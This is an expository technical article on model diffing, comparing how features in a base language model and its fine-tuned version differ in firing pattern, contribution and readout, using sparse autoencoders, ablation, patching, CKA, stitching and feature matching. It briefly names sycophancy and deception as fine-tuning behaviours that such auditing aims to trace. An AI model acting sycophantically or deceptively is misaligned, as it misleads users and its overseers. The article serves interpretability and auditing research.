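# When matched features in a base model and its fine-tuned version play different causal roles

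## Features, interventions and the parts of a causal role

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes the inside of a neural network, usually by comparing two language models. The first, the base model, has been through pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The second, the fine-tuned model, is the same network after further training, called post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the common stages of post-training, which are supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and then stages that optimise it for human or AI preferences. A fine-tuned model trained to be an assistant is called a chat model.

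The idea comes from software, where a programmer reviews a new version of a program by reading only the diff, the list of changed lines. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit a 2018 OpenAI team with applying this to safety by reviewing a new model for what changed since one already deployed. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so its changes should be limited in scope. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore consider the diff easier to study than the whole model. They hope to use it to find the source of behaviours that fine-tuning introduces, such as sycophancy, and perhaps one day deception.

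*Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models by their outputs alone, but model diffing more often examines their internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include two different kinds of finding: a feature or circuit that only one of the models has, and a difference in how the two models use one they share. The second is easy to miss because researchers who match similar-looking parts tend to count them as unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found the shared features highly aligned in almost all cases. They took this preliminary result to suggest that such features "represent the same concept, and perform the same function, in the two models". The claim about function is the doubtful part of this inference, and testing it requires some technical tools.

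### Activations, features and dictionaries

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds its output to its input, so an activation is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of the layers so far. Attention lets a token's activation draw on those of earlier tokens, but not later ones. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1, with the others fixed, multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

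At a given layer, let $h$ be the activation and $g$ the function computed by the later layers, so that the model's output is $g(h)$. Single entries of $h$ often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A feature is then a direction $d$ with a coefficient $z$ that gives its strength on each token, and the feature fires wherever $z$ is above zero.

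A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder computes one coefficient for each feature $k$,

$$z_k = \max(0,\; w_k \cdot h + b_k),$$

and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the coefficients,

$$\hat h = b + \sum_k z_k d_k .$$

Training minimises the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_k z_k$, which pushes most coefficients to zero. The directions $d_k$ are usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions, without making the coefficients any sparser. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. For example, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs with 65,536 features, of which 100 are active per token. The full set of directions is the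 SAE's dictionary.

Every feature therefore has two vectors, which can differ: the encoder row $w_k$ determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction $d_k$ is what it adds. The training objective also contains no term for $g$, so a direction can be very useful for rebuilding the activation even if the later layers ignore it. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. An SAE doesn't guarantee causal relevance, so researchers have to test for it by intervening on the feature.

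### Ablation, steering and patching

To ablate a feature, subtract its contribution $z\,d$ from the activation of every token and let the later layers run on what remains. The effect of the ablation is

$$g(h - z\,d) - g(h).$$

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses this form on vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a set of vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) works with a language model and starts both runs from the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead. In either form, the two runs differ only in the one feature. Comparing an ablated reconstruction with the untouched activation would wrongly count the SAE's reconstruction error as part of the effect.

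Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, so the later layers receive $h + s\,v$. Unlike in ablation, the experimenter must choose a strength $s$, and can steer on tokens where the feature never fired. The direction need not come from an SAE. A common method takes the mean activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracts the mean on prompts that do not.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, writes it into the Colosseum run, and measures the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the model processes the landmark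 at that location, rather than, say, the language of the sentence. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from cross-model patching, which keeps the input fixed and takes the activation from a second model. In that paper, activations from a specialised model are written into the base model's run.

Two features are functionally equivalent, regardless of how similar they look, when the same intervention on each has the same effect, within a stated tolerance and on stated inputs. Li allows the distance between the two ablation effects to be at most half the size of the first effect.

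### Three parts of a causal role

A feature's role in a model has three parts: its firing pattern (which inputs it fires on, and how strongly), its contribution (the vector it adds to the activation) and its readout (what the later layers do with that vector). Fine-tuning can change any of them.

Galichin and colleagues found features from a base model's dictionary that began to fire on harmful instructions after chat training, which is a change in firing pattern. A feature's contribution can also change in direction or size. Lindsey and colleagues saw low or negative alignment between the two models' directions for a few thousand shared features, and Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives an example of a change in readout. Ward, Lin and colleagues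 took a direction from the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and steered with it. This induced backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, in a descendant fine-tuned for reasoning but not in the base model.

Even within a single model, what activates a feature is a poor guide to how it affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of Gemma 2 on how well the tokens that activate them match the tokens their direction points to in the vocabulary, and separately on how far amplifying them promotes those tokens in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 fired reliably on the word "primary", but steering with it did nothing until the strength was so high that the model repeated "school" over and over. Another, at layer 22, scored zero on the first measure but steered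 the model into writing fluent sentences about hair.

The common measures differ in which of these parts they can register.

| Measure | Firing pattern | Contribution | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | no | direction only | no |
| Correlation of coefficients | yes | no | no |
| CKA between two layers | all features pooled | all features pooled | no |
| Steering at a set strength | no | direction only | yes |
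| Ablation | yes | yes | yes |
| Patching a whole activation | all features pooled | all features pooled | yes |

Decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Researchers use it to form matched pairs, one feature from each dictionary. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

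Li has a formula that shows how much the cosine leaves out even before the later layers come into it. Take two features with directions $d$ and $d'$, and collect their coefficients over all tokens into two long vectors $z$ and $z'$. The squared distance between what the two features add, summed over tokens, is $\|z\|^2 + \|z'\|^2 - 2c\,(z \cdot z')$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Divide by $\|z\|^2$ to get the layer error:

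$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the two coefficient vectors' lengths and $\rho$ is the cosine between them. The error is near zero only if $c$, $r$ and $\rho$ are all near 1. Even if two features point in exactly the same direction and fire equally strongly overall, $\rho$ must reach 0.875 for the error to fall to 0.25, the square of the one-half tolerance. If two such features fire on entirely different tokens, the error is 2, compared with 1 for a partner that never fires.

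Li built such a case deliberately by permuting an SAE's encoder rows among its features while leaving every decoder direction in place. Every pair kept a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed the ablation test. Such cases also arise by accident. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) ablated the directions that a poorly performing SAE had matched to 22 known features. In 17 of the 22 pairs, the matched direction never fired when the feature was present on its own, so removing it changed nothing. Ablation would also have no effect if the direction fired but later layers ignored it. Because ablation combines all three parts into one result, an experimenter has to check the coefficients to tell these cases apart.

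### A toy example with two coordinates

In a toy example, a base model and its fine-tuned version have identical activations on every input at a layer with two coordinates. They share a feature with direction $d = (1, 0)$. A single output logit is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with weights $(0, 1)$ in the base model and $(3, 1)$ in the fine-tuned one.

Suppose the feature fires on some input token with coefficient 2, and the activation is $(2, 5)$. The base model's logit is $0 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 5 = 5$, and the fine-tuned model's is $3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 5 = 11$. Ablating the feature subtracts $(2, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 5)$, so both models now give a logit of 5. The ablation leaves the base model's logit unchanged but lowers the fine-tuned model's by 6, which divides the output token's odds by about 400.

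Measurements at the layer do not reveal this difference. The decoder cosine is 1 because the direction is the same vector in both models, and CKA is 1 and the layer error is 0 because the activations are the same. A crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once, would be trained on two identical sets of activations, so it could not distinguish the feature as specific to either model. Cross-model patching also fails, because copying the activation from one model into the other replaces it with an identical one. Steering does reveal the difference, since adding $s\,d$ moves the logit by 0 in one model and by $3s$ in the other.

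Real fine-tuning changes a layer's activations, so the example is an extreme, but something close to it does occur. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, joined the earlier layers of one model to the later layers of another, using Llama-3.1-8B and a descendant trained on mathematics, OpenMath2. On maths prompts, Zhou measured the margin between the logit of OpenMath2's top token and that of the base model's top token. Swapping in OpenMath2's later layers raised this margin by 3.43 logits when the incoming activations came from the base model, and by 3.28 when they came from OpenMath2 itself. The later layers had learned to do something new with activations that the base model already produced. In several instruction-following descendants of the same base, by contrast, the later layers lost much of their effect when given the base model's activations.

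The toy example is also too simple because its readout is linear, so the effect of an ablation depends only on the coefficient. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same features of Gemma 2 2B across many contexts and found that the resulting logit changes rarely lay along a single direction. A pair of features can therefore be equivalent on one set of prompts but not on another, so the definition has to specify the inputs.

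### Three kinds of comparison

Papers on matching features ask at least three different questions, and results from one often turn up as evidence for another.

Some studies, including Li's, compare two dictionaries of one model. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn different features, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same. Because the model has only one set of later layers, two features that add the same vectors to the same tokens must have the same effect on the output. Li could therefore predict the outcome of an ablation test from the layer error alone, and was wrong on at most 1.3% of matched pairs in any setting on the first set of test images. The same prediction would fail completely in the toy example because the later layers differ.

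Other work compares two models trained separately from different seeds. Barez and colleagues call this the study of convergent learning, and CKA and related measures come from it. Two such models share no coordinate system, so a direction in one has no meaning in the other until someone finds a mapping between the two. The measures therefore ignore rotations of the activation space.

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and largely keeps its coordinates. Zhou tested this on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models by fitting the best rotation between their activations on half of the prompts. Correcting for that rotation on the other half barely changed the main result, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. It is therefore reasonable to compare directions between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not between unrelated models. Fine-tuning can still change all three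 parts of a feature's causal role, including the readout.

Only this last comparison bears directly on what post-training did. The other two supply most of the methods, and the work on seeds also supplies a baseline. An auditor who trains one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model will find mismatched features even if fine-tuning changed nothing, because the SAEs were trained separately. Comparing two SAEs trained on the base model shows how much mismatch to expect from separate training alone.

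## Comparing whole layers: similarity scores and substitution tests

To find where fine-tuning changed a model, a researcher can start by comparing whole layers, which requires no feature dictionary and gives one number per layer. A similarity score such as CKA needs only the activations, whereas a substitution test puts some or all of a layer's activations from one model into the other and measures the output. The two methods often lead to different conclusions about the same pair of layers.

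### Linear CKA on four prompts

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as a measure of similarity between neural networks in 2019, and later work mostly uses its linear form. To compute it, run both models on the same inputs and collect the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Subtract each column's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

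where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, describe the same quantity in terms of pairs of inputs. For each layer, take the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs and write the results in a list. CKA is the cosine between the two layers' lists.

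Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and a base model produces these centred activations on four prompts:

| Prompt | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 3 | 1 |
| English, harmless | 3 | −1 |
| French, harmful | −3 | 1 |
| French, harmless | −3 | −1 |

The first coordinate encodes the language and the second encodes harm. The later layers produce a refusal whenever the second coordinate is positive. The matrix $X^\top X$ has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\approx 36.22$.

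If fine-tuning sets the second coordinate to zero on every prompt, the only non-zero entry of both $Y^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ is 36, so CKA is $36^2/(36.22\times 36)\approx 0.994$. The layer no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but the score has dropped by only 0.006. If fine-tuning erases the first coordinate instead, the refusals don't change, but CKA falls to $4^2/(36.22\times 4)\approx 0.11$.

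The score behaves this way because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. The language coordinate has 9 times the variance of the harm coordinate, so it gets 81 times the weight. Weighting by variance alone would have made the score more sensitive to the harm coordinate, which holds 10% of the total variance.

CKA also ignores rotation and overall scale. If $Y = XR$ for a rotation $R$, all three norms equal $\|X^\top X\|_F$ and the score is 1. If $Y = cX$, a factor of $c^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But a rotation can greatly change what the later layers compute. Rotating the four activations by 90 degrees turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, so the second coordinate now holds the language. Unchanged later layers would then refuse every English prompt and answer every French one, even though CKA is exactly 1.

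A base model and its fine-tuned version largely share coordinates, so a rotation between them is a real change that the later layers would have to compensate for. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) rules out CKA as a target for aligning two networks for the same reason. CKA scores rotated solutions equally, but most of them would not work as inputs to a trained model.

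### CKA in trained networks

Fine-tuned image models show a similar gap between geometry and features. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one space. They fine-tuned its image encoder in several ways on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They then applied an SAE trained only on the original encoder to each fine-tuned version and measured what share of the original features survived.

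| Image encoder | CKA with original | Feature overlap | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.28 |
| Weights averaged with the original's (WiSE-FT) | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Penalty on any change in activations (L2) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Penalty on newly active features (SAE-FT) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

In the L2 row, CKA rounds to 1.00, yet a third of the features changed and ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 82.8%. Morelli and colleagues also trained the classifier that reads the activations, so some of that gain may come from the new readout, which CKA does not measure. The overlap figures also need some caution, because this SAE keeps a fixed number of features per image and a small shift can swap one feature for another with little effect. After standard fine-tuning, the SAE's error exceeds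 the variance of the activations, so an overlap of 0.19 mostly means that the dictionary no longer fits. Nobody ablated the lost features to test whether they mattered.

Csiszárik and colleagues cite an observation that when a network was trained on one task after another (continual learning), CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks fell drastically.

CKA can just as easily err in the opposite direction, falling when a layer remains about as useful as before. Csiszárik and colleagues cut a trained image classifier at one layer and inserted a linear map that initially changed nothing. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between the old and new activations while keeping the classifier accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. For comparison, separately trained networks of a similar kind averaged 0.92 after a fitted map had aligned them. *Revisiting Model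 Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) gives a simpler example, in which appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer lowers CKA without changing anything useful.

Shkolnikov (2026) found the same thing without engineering it. The study used linear probes, which are simple regressions from activations to a known quantity, to predict finger-joint angles from vision encoders' activations. Over 28 pairs of encoders, CKA had no detectable relation to the difference in probe accuracy (rank correlation 0.03). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.41, but their probes explained nearly the same share of variance, 0.559 and 0.551. Shkolnikov's explanation makes this somewhat less surprising, since with 1,024 coordinates and only five angles to predict, many different projections will do equally well. A probe also shows only that the information is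 present, and the encoder may not use it.

### Raising CKA on purpose

If geometric similarity were a good guide to function, training a dictionary for more similarity should make its features more interchangeable. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested this across languages within single models. Because the same later layers run on both sides of each comparison, a changed readout cannot explain any gap found.

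Bogdanov and Huang tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on school maths problems in six languages. At each of 78 layers across these models, they trained an ordinary SAE and a second one with an extra loss term, which rewards the encoder for giving similar coefficients to the same problem in any language. They then ran a patching test on both SAEs. To compare German and English, for example, they took the features that fire on a problem in both languages, replaced their German coefficients with the English ones, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and ran the later layers. They measured how far the next-token probabilities moved (their KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions), subtracted the same quantity for same-language swaps, and divided the result by the number of features swapped. Lower values mean the features are more interchangeable.

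| Model | Layers tested | Rise in CKA | Layers with a functional gain | Features shared under the ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 0.19 | 11 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.23 | 14 | 13–51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 0.57 | 7 | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 20 | 0.24 | 7 | 1–17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 0.33 | 0 | 87–96% |

CKA rose at nearly every layer, but the features became more interchangeable at only 39 of the 78 layers. Llama had the largest rise in CKA, yet its features became more interchangeable at fewer than half its layers. In Gemma, the features became less interchangeable at every layer. At Gemma's layer 28, disruption per feature rose from 0.013 to 0.050, and the share of swaps that changed the model's top token rose from 22% to 44%.

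CKA rises partly because the extra loss term trains for almost exactly what CKA measures on the coefficients. This makes the study a good warning about optimising a similarity score, but weaker evidence about similarity that arises naturally. Dividing by the number of features also makes some of the successes look better than they are. At layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, disruption per feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, which counts as a gain. But the second SAE shared about 47 features between languages, compared with 19 for the first, so total disruption rose from roughly 0.88 to 1.36, and top-token changes rose from 26% to 30%. The patching itself looks sound, because swapping in coefficients from a different problem, or shuffling them among the shared features, did more damage than the genuine swap in 25 of 28 checks.

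### Model stitching

Stitching asks whether one model can work with another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and two groups developed it independently in 2021. Write $h_A$ for model A's activation at some layer and $g_B$ for model B's later layers. The stitched model computes

$$g_B(s(h_A)),$$

where $s$ is a simple map, usually a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The experimenter trains only $s$ and leaves both models as they are. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the error of the stitched model minus the error of B on its own. Unlike a CKA of 0.8, a penalty of 3 percentage points has an obvious meaning.

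In 2021, Bansal and colleagues stitched together image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, with a penalty of at most 3%. The penalty was at most 5% when they stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, although CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. An untrained network stitched badly, particularly at deeper layers, so the map was not simply learning the task by itself. Csiszárik and colleagues reported similar results that year, with the stitched network keeping 80% of B's accuracy in the worst case. Both groups concluded that networks trained for the same task learn largely compatible representations.

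They had mostly fitted the map by task loss matching, which adjusts $s$ until the stitched model's final output is good. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried direct matching, which adjusts $s$ until $s(h_A)$ is as close as possible to B's own activation $h_B$, and they evaluated the output only after fitting. Direct matching did worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers. At the time, this seemed to favour task loss matching.

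### When a flexible map succeeds too easily

The trouble with task loss matching is that a map trained for good output may achieve it regardless of what the two layers have in common. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues reported that even distant layers of a classifier often stitch together with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity then devised a test that any similarity measure should pass. They stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network and checked whether each layer came out as most similar to itself.

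| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different seeds, ResNet-18 | Different seeds, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

The figures are the share of layers that each measure identified correctly across ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti). In the right-hand columns, the correct answer is the corresponding layer of a network trained from another seed. Task loss matching failed the easy version of the test even though its training started from the directly matched map, which is the identity when a layer is stitched to itself.

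Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained map was producing activations that B would never produce itself but that happened to trigger the right answer. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector completely separated the task-matched activations from B's own. Other interventions can produce unnatural activations too. Direct matching largely avoids this problem because its objective pulls the mapped activations towards real ones. When it did produce abnormal activations, accuracy was also low. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching as a measure of similarity. They use task loss matching only to show that layers are incompatible, which they conclude when even such a permissive map fails.

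Direct matching minimises squared distance, so like CKA it gives most weight to high-variance directions and may lose a low-variance direction that the later layers depend on. When that happens, the loss at least shows up as a drop in accuracy.

A harder objection is that two layers can be compatible and still carry different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu showed in 2025 that networks relying on different visual cues stitch together well, and they called the resulting similarity misleading. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) followed this up in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, and included direct matching among their methods of fitting the map. They trained model A on small photographs with a few added pixels whose colour revealed the class, and model B on the ordinary photographs. Model A learned the shortcut so thoroughly that it did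 barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. Yet when they stitched A's early layers into B, the deep layers agreed closely with B's own predictions under every fitting method.

The likely reason is that the deep layers of a classifier group inputs by class. Once A has grouped the cat images, a simple map can move them to where B represents cats, regardless of how A recognised them. Two language models might stitch together for the same reason if they refuse the same prompts, even if one refuses because of the content and the other because of a keyword.

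Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. For each training image, they optimise random noise until it produces nearly the same activation in A's early layers as the original does. They fit the map on these synthetic images, using B's responses to them as targets, and then test it on normal images. If B relies on the same cues as A, it responds to a synthetic image much as it would to the original, so the map works on normal images. Otherwise, the map is fitted to the wrong targets and fails. Under this test, the similarity between the shortcut model and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. Similarity also fell somewhat between networks that differed only in their seed, so the test may be too strict for some purposes. So far it has been applied only to image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for deciding which version of the test is best.

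### Why stitching has to work in both directions

In the four-prompt example where fine-tuning erased the harm coordinate, an auditor who stitches the base model's early layers into the fine-tuned model's later layers will find a perfect fit, because the map can discard the coordinate that the fine-tuned model lacks. No map can work in the other direction, because nothing in the fine-tuned layer indicates which prompts are harmful.

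Almudévar and Ortega (2026) generalize this in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Usable information is the amount by which a layer's activations can lower the prediction loss of a limited class of predictors, such as linear ones. They show that the extra loss from stitching A into B, compared with B on its own, equals the usable information about the task that B's layer has and A's lacks. (They count the extra loss as zero if the stitched model does better than B.) A perfect stitch from A to B therefore means that A has everything B uses, though A may also contain more. The standard example is two consecutive layers of one network. The earlier layer always stitches into the later one, because the network already computes a suitable map between them, but the reverse usually fails if that map discards information.

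The score for a pair of layers is therefore the worse of the scores in its two directions. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, the two directions often agreed, but they differed greatly for many pairs. None of the models was a transformer.

Almudévar and Ortega also argue that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. In their experiments, the chance that a stitched model kept over 95% of B's accuracy approached 1 as the layers came closer to reconstructing each other perfectly. In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked how well the layers reconstructed each other ($R^2 = 0.94$). *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also supports this view by bounding a stitched model's error in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based.

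Matched layers can still play different causal roles despite these results, because the guarantee holds for perfect similarity, and a layer that scores slightly below 1 can have lost something important. In the example, the fine-tuned layer had lost all information about harm at a CKA of 0.994.

The more important reason is that "functional similarity" here refers to the information an ideal readout could extract from a layer. Almudévar and Ortega state that the two models' actual outputs may differ. The two models in the earlier toy example, with identical activations but different readouts, stitch together perfectly in both directions without a map. A stitching penalty compares $g_B(s(h_A))$ with $g_B(h_B)$, both of which use B's later layers, so it cannot detect any difference between the two models' readouts. Detecting that difference requires feeding the same activations to both sets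 of later layers, as Zhou did with Llama-3.1-8B and its mathematical descendant.

### Swapping only the part that matters

Stitching replaces the whole activation, so the map only needs to find one acceptable activation for each output. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces just a part of it. The method learns a rotation for each model, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, that collects the directions relevant to behaviour into the first few coordinates. It then takes those coordinates from A, puts them into B, and leaves the rest of B's activation alone:

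$$h_B^{\text{new}} = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big].$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. Training adjusts the rotations until B continues as A would have. It does the same for swaps from B to A, and for swaps between two inputs of the same model, which makes the method less likely to use directions that have no effect on behaviour. The score is the share of new swaps that produce the expected output, measured for the swap direction with the lowest share.

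Grant compared this score with CKA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists. The networks had learned to read between 1 and 20 items and then output the same number of tokens. Some were GRUs, recurrent networks that carry a single state vector from one token to the next, and others were two-layer transformers. Swaps between two GRUs worked well at both the input embeddings and the hidden state, although the embeddings had a low RSA score. Swaps between a GRU and a transformer mostly failed, even though the hidden states had fairly high CKA and RSA scores.

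Independent evidence supports the swap results in the second disagreement. Earlier work showed that these transformers count the items again at every step instead of storing a running total as a GRU does. Overwriting the state at one token therefore doesn't affect the transformer's later behavior the way it would a GRU's. The first disagreement is less convincing, because it largely disappeared when Grant computed RSA with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

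The swaps were also a stricter test than stitching. Between GRUs, a stitching map of rank 2 (one that passes only two dimensions of information) gave nearly perfect results, while the swaps needed about four dimensions. Grant's explanation is that a stitching map can use directions that have no effect in A, and does not have to work despite natural variation in the rest of B's activation.

In one experiment, Grant fine-tuned three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on toxic text and three on non-toxic text, then swapped activations between them and measured how often the receiving model predicted the tokens that the other had written. Toxic models matched other toxic models better than they matched non-toxic ones, but the non-toxic models showed no significant difference. An auditor could in principle compare a new model with known toxic ones in this way. But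 the method learns a separate rotation for each model, so it would still count two subspaces as equivalent if fine-tuning had moved one of them to new directions. After a low score, the auditor would also still have to search a whole subspace for the features responsible.

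## Matching single features by direction

Layer scores and subspace swaps do not give an auditor a list of the features that changed. To get one, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and pair the features whose decoder directions are similar. The pairing needs only the weights of the two SAEs, with no prompts or interventions.

### Pairing two dictionaries

Matching by direction uses two SAEs, one trained on the base model's activations at some layer and the other on the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer. The method scales every decoder direction to length 1, then takes the inner product of each direction in the first SAE with each direction in the second. Each inner product is the decoder cosine for that pair of features. Two SAEs with 16,384 features each give about 268 million decoder cosines.

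In nearest-neighbour matching, each feature in the first dictionary takes the partner with the highest cosine, and several features may take the same one. *Aligned Training* (2026) averages these highest cosines to measure how well two dictionaries agree. The Hungarian algorithm, which *PhysSAE* (2026) applies to networks that solve physics equations, instead finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine:

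$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_k d_k \cdot d'_{\pi(k)} .$$

The two rules can disagree even when each dictionary has only two features:

| Decoder cosine | Fine-tuned feature 1 | Fine-tuned feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Base feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Suppose base feature 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with fine-tuned feature 1 and 0.80 with fine-tuned feature 2, while base feature 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.30 with the same two features. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both base features with fine-tuned feature 1. The Hungarian algorithm uses each feature at most once and maximizes total similarity, so it pairs base feature 1 with fine-tuned feature 2 and base feature 2 with fine-tuned feature 1, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.20. When the dictionaries are the same size, the Hungarian algorithm also gives every feature a partner, including features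 with no real counterpart.

Researchers therefore discard pairs below a threshold. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also matches the encoder rows, and counts a feature as shared only if both matchings choose the same partner with cosines above 0.7. This is a useful safeguard, but the study takes the absolute value of the decoder cosine, so two opposite decoder directions can count as a perfect match even though they push the activation in opposite ways.

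One-to-one matching also works poorly when two dictionaries divide a concept differently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which one dictionary has a single feature and the other has several with the same direction, each firing on a different part of the single feature's inputs. All of them have a decoder cosine of 1 with the single feature, but one-to-one matching can pair it with only one of them.

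Their alternative is optimal transport, which lets a feature divide its weight among several partners. A feature's weight is its mean squared coefficient as a share of the dictionary's total, and the method tends to move weight between features that fire together. They tried this on two SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. A feature for "mom", "dad" and "my" in one SAE sent 98.75% of its weight to a single feature in the other, but that weight made up only 54.76% of the receiving feature's total. A list of matched pairs would not show this asymmetry.

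### Matching by coefficients or by promoted tokens

A second method matches features by when they fire. It runs both models on the same text, records each feature's coefficient on every token, and correlates these lists between models. A third method compares the output tokens that features promote. It multiplies each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into logits. This gives one number per vocabulary token, and the method correlates these lists between models. The numbers estimate the feature's direct effect on the output, ignoring its effects through later layers.

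*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* measured both correlations on Gemma-2b fine-tuned for Python and Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. It applied each base model's SAE to both the base and fine-tuned versions, so every feature had a known counterpart without matching.

| | Gemma-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of coefficients | 0.39 | 0.958 |
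| Correlation of promoted tokens | 0.952 | 0.9996 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Variance explained, fine-tuned model | −10.27 | 0.58 |

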